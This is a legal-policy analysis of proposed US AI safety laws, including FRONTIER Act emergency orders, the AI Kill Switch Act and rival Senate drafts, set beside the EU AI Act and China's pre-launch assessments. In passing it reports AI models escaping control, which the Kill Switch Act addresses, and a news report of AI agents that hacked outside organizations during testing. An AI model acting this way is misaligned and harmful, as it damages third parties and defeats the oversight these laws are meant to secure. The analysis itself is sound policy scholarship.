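A very large developer that hires its IVO 30 days late faces a maximum fine of $30 million, at $1 million a day. A developer just above the revenue threshold has taken in $5 billion over 36 months, or about $137 million per 30 days. The maximum fine would be 0.6% of its three-year revenue, or 22% of its average revenue for 30 days. For a developer with $150 billion in revenue over the same three years, it would be 0.7% of average 30-day revenue.

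A fixed maximum penalty thus deters the smallest of the very large developers most. The largest might pay it if launching before an assessment were worth more than $1 million a day to them. A court order would deter them more, because a judge can punish defiance as contempt. Congress could also tie the maximum to revenue.

Only the registration clause forbids release outright. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has registered with Commerce, and a developer that violates this faces a fine of $10,000 a day. Registration requires a fee and details of the company's owners and contacts, but not test results, so it isn't an approval requirement.

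### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can be narrow. For example, it might exclude certain users or apply only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A literal reading would cover a risk that exists now, even if no attack is near. A chatbot model that could materially help someone cause an outbreak would qualify even if nobody was planning one. The Secretary could then use section 8 to stop a company from publishing a model's weights after a test showed such a risk. A judge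 might well read the phrase more strictly because the power is so drastic, and Congress should clarify what it means.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding, with facts and reasons |
| Warning | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent | A provisional order must already be in force |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
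| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order follows | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

For example, Commerce might serve a provisional order on the large company on 1 March. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. If it waits until 11 March, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses by 15 April, so the Secretary might issue a final order on 14 April, which would last until 13 July. The company's model could be unavailable for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a new finding, and the Act sets no limit on renewals. Requesting the hearing immediately would usually let the company get to court sooner.

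At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In court, the burden would be on the company to show that the final order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful before a judge could set it aside. If releasing the model counts as speech, that arrangement gives less protection than the procedures *Freedman* requires for a prior restraint.

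Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, more than twice the daily revenue of a developer at the very-large threshold. Wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes section 8 as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The updated version of the bill may change these figures.

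### Who could say no under the rival proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would tie testing more closely to release. Nobody could deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without joining a Department of Energy testing programme and handing over what the department requested, which could include the weights. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, but it could not refuse a release because of a bad result. Since the bill requires only participation, a developer might even release its model before testing is finished.

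The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, and does not specify who imposes it. A minimum that high would hurt small developers most. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, which could include the small firm in the example. If the firm had $10 million in assets, a 30-day violation would cost it at least $30 million.

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare at an airport, because the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence. The Court has not decided whether companies have the same protection, but setting a maximum fine and allowing lower ones would avoid the dispute. The scheme might come to a vote as part of a larger package, since a broad AI draft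 from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections with the same headings.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers models already in use. Large commercial developers would have to be able to shut their models down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser restriction, but only after deciding that a listed incident had occurred. Most of these incidents involve models that escape control. Unintended conduct by a model also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, so in a biological attack the Secretary might be able to act only after those deaths. Developers would face fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

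In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a draft with a more direct power to block releases. Stan reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks and disagreed about who should run the tests. The draft would also have created a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It might have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

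Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes a draft that would involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a model. According to Stan, a company could challenge the decision in court. These accounts leave it unclear whether the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model, or the company would have to sue while its model stayed off the market. The senators had published no text by the time their talks stalled.

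Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Her October framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards, followed by "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide said some subjects, such as biological weapons, might need national security expertise. The framework does not specify how it would be enforced, though the aide mentioned civil and criminal penalties.

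The newest proposal, from 4 December, is the *AI Threat Prevention Act* by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The act would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and it would ban the most dangerous systems.

| | Who tests | Must testing come before release? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, auditor and IVO | No | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
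| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | The developer must at least be taking part | Nobody, on the basis of results |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing duty | No | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Disputed | Unsettled | The government, with a role for federal courts |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside groups | Testing is continuous; timing before release is open | Open |
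| Future of Life Institute proposal | Independent testers | Yes | Congress itself, by banning some systems |

None of the three bills with published text lets an official refuse release simply because a model failed a biological test, unless section 8 has the broad meaning described above. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI's capacity to keep up limits how effective such a requirement can be.

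Still, a hard deadline stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, and it gives Congress a reason to fund the evaluators properly. For open weights, Congress could let the government ask a judge for a short extension if it has found a specific danger.

### Whether a developer gets a hearing first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take someone's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Courts decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things: how much the decision mattered to him, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much a better one would help, and how much of a burden the better procedure would place on the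 government. It ruled that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because Eldridge could recover any benefits wrongly withheld.

An AI company that lost months of sales could not count on recovering the money from the government. The risk of error is also considerable, because biological tests are uncertain and the developer knows its safeguards better than Commerce does. Both points favour a hearing before the order. But the possibility of mass deaths justifies acting first in a real emergency.

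In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, with a hearing for the operator afterwards. An operator who asked for temporary relief was entitled to an answer within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The Court accepted that a decision on his suspension might take 90 days, because the indictment was independent evidence against him.

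Under these precedents, section 8's default of notice and a chance to fix the problem is sound, and so is its exception for urgent cases if Commerce uses it sparingly. The 30 days allowed for a decision after a hearing request is more doubtful, particularly if Commerce acted without warning and had no outside evaluation to support it. A failed test by an IVO might provide that support, as the indictment did in *Mallen*. Before Commerce places a hold on an unreleased model, there is time for a hearing because nobody can download the model yet.

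The Act's more serious due process problem is that its criminal penalty also covers provisional orders. No court may consider an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final order follows. If the provisional order lapses, the Act provides no route for that challenge. An engineer could therefore face prison for violating an order whose factual basis no judge had examined.

The government would cite *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court barred a meat dealer from challenging wartime price controls at his criminal trial. But Congress had given him another way to do so, which he had not used. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that when an official's earlier decision is an element of a crime, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance to get that decision reviewed. Congress could meet this requirement by letting a judge review provisional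 orders within days.

The Act preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether a developer could claim that a particular order violated its free speech rights even if the section itself is valid. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court required Congress to be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, so a judge would probably hear the claim.

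### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, which affects who may impose a fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission used its own administrative judge to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to a jury, because the claim resembled a common-law fraud action and the fine was meant to punish him.

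The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because the government must sue in federal court to collect its fines. A jury could decide whether the developer broke the law. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a judge could then set the fine.

The Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because Homeland Security would hold its own hearing and impose the fine itself. The department would rely on *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules without a jury. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case but did not overrule it. The comparison to *Atlas Roofing* is reasonable for a duty to maintain an off switch, which has no obvious common-law equivalent. It is weaker for a developer accused of lying in an incident report, because that accusation resembles common-law fraud.

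Congress could avoid the issue by having the US attorney general sue for these fines too. The shutdown order could still take effect first, because the jury right generally covers claims for money, not orders to do or stop doing something.

### Political misuse and how to limit it

An official who can shut down a product can also threaten to do so to demand favours from the company that sells it, and the threat could work even if no order followed. For example, a Secretary of Commerce might threaten a rival of the president's allies, or press a developer to change how its chatbot discusses an election.

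Section 8 contains several safeguards. The Secretary must notify four congressional committees within three days and state what the developer can do to get the order lifted. A second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. The developer can also see the information the Secretary relied on.

Judges can reject a dishonest explanation even under a lenient standard of review. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the department said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this explanation was contrived and sent the decision back to the department. Section 8 uses the same standard for final orders, but provisional orders would do much of their damage before a court could apply it.

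The technical safeguards are weaker. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but the Under Secretary cannot veto the order and is appointed by the Secretary. Congress could require CAISI to give its own written opinion, which would go to the committees whether or not it supported the order.

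Another safeguard is the clause making section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would prevent officials from repeating the June export controls on that ground. But an official who cited a smaller danger could still use older powers with fewer safeguards. Congress should extend the clause to other safety grounds, or at least require similar procedures for them.

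Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft with a similar approach. It would limit federal action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The threshold would be 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Critics objected that the draft would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. They have a point about cases just below the threshold, but a high threshold makes it harder to invent a pretext for stopping a model, and the government could deal with smaller dangers through fines and correction plans.

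### Civil liability and protection for developers that comply

Victims' lawsuits can also help enforce a mandate, even when officials are unwilling to act. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim would have to show that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would remove that requirement for catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. Courts already apply this kind of strict liability to blasting and other unusually dangerous work.

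The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. Such contracts could affect the small firm in the example, which had little say in how the original model was built. Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, which may be harder than proving carelessness. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

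Developers would like something in return for complying, such as immunity for a model that passed its tests. The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs in this way but not developers. Immunity would encourage developers to take part and to share bad results early. But a company that passed an outdated test could then have no financial reason to look for a risk the test missed. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore treats liability for severe harm, without blanket immunity, as the backstop for the other duties.

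A compromise would be to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a danger and hid it. Congress could also cap damages in exchange for compulsory insurance, as it did for nuclear power. The Supreme Court upheld that cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Either protection should end if the developer removes the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

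### Published weights, foreign developers and anonymous adapters

All these sanctions work best against a company that has American assets and still controls its model. If the company in the example published its chatbot's weights on Monday and Commerce issued an order on Friday, it would have to take the files down. Under the July text, the order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and later models trained substantially on the original's answers.

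But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know about it and act in concert with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and shares them independently. The Kill Switch Act does not cover open weights. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once it is online.

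Daily fines also work poorly for a release that can't be reversed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't specify how long the violation lasts if a developer publishes weights without taking part in the testing programme and joins a week later. It could be one day, a week or forever. Congress could instead set a single large penalty, scaled to the developer's resources, for publishing untested weights.

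A foreign developer that sells hosted access in the United States risks losing customers there, and a court can reach its American assets. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights may have no American customers or assets. Courts also presume that federal statutes apply only within the country. Under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome that presumption, and the FRONTIER Act has nothing more specific. Even if Congress wrote a clearer rule and an American court imposed a fine, a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it.

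Congress could regulate American intermediaries instead, as it did with TikTok. It might forbid cloud companies from selling access to a foreign frontier model until CAISI had tested it. CAISI would not need the developer's cooperation, because it could download the public weights. The Office of Rep. Lieu reports that officials have already debated restricting Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. A ban on private downloads would be much harder to enforce than a rule for cloud companies, and it would raise questions about the right to receive foreign speech, which the Supreme Court protected in *Lamont*.

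People who modify models anonymously are even harder to deter. They can remove a model's biological safeguards, post the result under a false name and disappear before anyone knows whom to sue. The website hosting the model is easier to find. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives websites 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and Congress could write a similar rule for model weights that CAISI had found dangerous. Websites could recognize exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but even a trivial change to the weights changes the fingerprint. A takedown rule would therefore slow distribution but not stop it, and DNA screening would still be needed.

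## Mandates in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already require some developers to test AI models, so Congress can study rules that officials are applying now. The European rules cover biological weapons but let the developer decide whether to release a model. China requires official clearance before many public AI services can launch, but its tests mostly concern political and social content.

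### The EU's power to harmonise the market

Like Congress, the European Union (EU) has only the powers its founding documents grant it. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU replace differing national laws with common ones so that goods and services can move freely between member states.

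European judges limit this power much as the Supreme Court limited the commerce power in *Lopez*. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising. The ban covered items such as café ashtrays and parasols, which had little to do with trade between countries. The Court held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market, but it accepted that public health can be a decisive reason for a law that does remove obstacles to trade.

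A duty to test chatbot models fits within these limits, because developers sell them throughout the EU and separate national tests would obstruct those sales. Legislators can act before conflicting national laws appear if such laws are likely.

### Which models must be tested

The Act's testing duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, whereas the US Commerce Department could only raise the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

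Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these duties.

The large company's chatbot model is at 30 times the threshold, and the university's genome model is at one-fifth of it. The small firm is exempt under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which contain a rule that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For the small firm, that would be roughly 6.7×10^25 operations, and it used 10^21. Anyone who strips out a model's biological safeguards is also exempt, as they would be under Commerce's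 2024 proposal.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify any biological test. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Qureshi and colleagues note that its safety chapter treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as core systemic risks, which signatories must assess and mitigate. A signatory sets its risk limits in advance, tests the model against them, and proceeds with release only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. By the time of release, it must normally send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining that judgement.

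Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model already assessed. They are also exempt if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. This second exemption avoids a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which the duty to hire an IVO might never begin. But it could also reward a developer that offers evaluators poor terms and attracts nobody.

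Signing the code does not prove compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirmed that such codes give no presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate. A developer that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

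The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). PPC Land reports that enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

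A developer with €50 billion in turnover could therefore face a €1.5 billion fine. A single violation would have to last more than four years to incur a fine that large at the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission's evaluations work. The Commission must specify in a written decision what access it needs, which may include source code, weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which questions evaluators ask. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

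The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it. In urgent cases, however, Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The article sets no time limit and does not require a judge's approval.

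A developer might challenge the power to ban a release, because the regulation cites only provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a ban seems to go further than that. The Commission could reply that the Act itself lets it require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Early enforcement and unreleased models

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic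 over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). As of early December, the Commission appears not to have fined a model developer or recalled a model. Its new enforcement team has 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

These incidents happened during testing, and it is unclear whether the Act applies at that stage. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation focused on the moment of sale. It is also unclear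 whether the Act would apply if an employee misused an unreleased model for biological work.

No developer needs official consent to release a general-purpose model in the EU, even one with systemic risk. Some high-risk AI systems, however, must pass an outside assessment before anyone can sell them. Under the July amendment, the AI Office will be responsible for that assessment when the system runs on its developer's own general-purpose model. In practice, this mainly affects biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and the rules for them start in December 2027.

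### Whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model

Qureshi and colleagues examined whether the Act covers ESM3, a family of protein models. They think it should, and argue as follows:

1. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into other software. ESM3 can predict protein structures, identify functions and design new proteins. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes) also suggests that a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion.
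2. Another recital counts lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks.
3. The Commission can designate a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations. The annex that guides such decisions mentions biological sequences as an example of what a model might take in or produce.

The evidence on capability is weaker than the legal argument. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The evidence that ESM3 can design proteins is stronger. Chan and colleagues report that it produced a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of its closest known relative,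 though this result doesn't measure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

The paper also seems to misstate the training compute of the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the only downloadable one. It reports 1.07×10^24 operations for training on 771 billion tokens, but the usual estimate gives about 6.5×10^21. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which is available only through a hosted service.

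The difference matters because the Commission's guidelines describe a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 operations and able to generate language. The open version of ESM3 would fit neither part of that description. The largest version would fit only the first, because it works with proteins instead of human language. The guidelines also list models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples outside the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The university's genome model would be in the same position, and the university could also invoke the Act's exemption for models built solely for scientific research.

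Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. That would be quick, but a developer could challenge the designation by arguing that a protein model is not general-purpose. Their alternative is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be slower but more legally secure. Congress could avoid the problem by treating biological models as a separate category, as the 2023 order did.

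### China's assessment before public launch

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public there are exempt.

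Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". A 2018 regulation defines these broadly as services that give people a channel to express opinions or could move them to act together. Public chatbots routinely go through the process. The developer assesses its own service or hires someone else to, then submits the results through its provincial office. The process is formally a filing, but it works much like an approval requirement because a service must complete it before opening to the public. Officials had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

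*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the assessment and is the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in specialized uses. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

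None of the 31 risks mentions biological weapons, though an examiner might treat help with such weapons as a threat to national security. The document separately urges developers to be alert to the danger of people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it prescribes no test for that danger. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which is not binding, describes the same danger.

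In China, the large company's chatbot would need clearance, but the university's genome model almost certainly would not, because it doesn't give the public a way to express opinions. The rules also focus on services inside China, not on weights that a Chinese laboratory publishes worldwide. Americans can therefore learn very little from Chinese clearance about whether a Chinese open-weight model is biologically safe.

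### What each state may demand

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression. European judges ask whether a restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, rather than applying the American levels of scrutiny. The July amendment, for example, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to its recitals, the ban interferes with expression but is closely tailored.

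European human rights law does not forbid prior restraint either. In *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), newspapers challenged court orders that stopped them from printing material from a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights held that such orders need the most careful scrutiny. It accepted the orders made before the book came out in the United States, but not their continuation afterwards, because the secrets were by then public. A developer of open-weight models could make the same argument once a comparable foreign model was available.

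China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution. A developer there therefore has no realistic way to contest a test of the political content of its model's output.

| Feature | Could Congress copy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU: officials can change the threshold and designate smaller models | Yes | The statute would need fixed criteria, so that the agency has an intelligible principle |
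| EU: modified models count only above a third of the original compute | Yes, with an exception for removing safeguards | It gives small firms clear notice |
| EU: outside evaluators, unless a real search finds none | Yes | It mainly regulates conduct |
| EU: maximum fine tied to turnover | Yes | It deters the largest developers, though courts would still check for excess |
| EU: developer must explain why the risk is acceptable | Doubtful | It resembles the climate-risk assessments in *Sanchez* |
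| EU: interim ban on release without a judge | Only in an emergency, with prompt review | *Freedman* and due process |
| China: clearance depends on political content | No | It would fail strict scrutiny |
| China: limit on wrongly refused questions | As a measurement to report | Forcing a chatbot to answer could be compelled speech |

A pass mark like China's would need to be much stricter for biology, since a model that gave dangerous help one time in ten could still score 90%. Measuring wrongful refusals would be useful, though, because it would show whether a developer had passed a safety test by making its model useless to vaccine researchers.

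An American developer that sells a frontier model in Europe must already do much of the testing that Congress might require. Congress could accept those evaluations, which would reduce the cost of a federal mandate and weaken any argument that it is unduly burdensome. But Congress cannot rely on the European rules alone, because they don't stop a developer from launching in the United States first.
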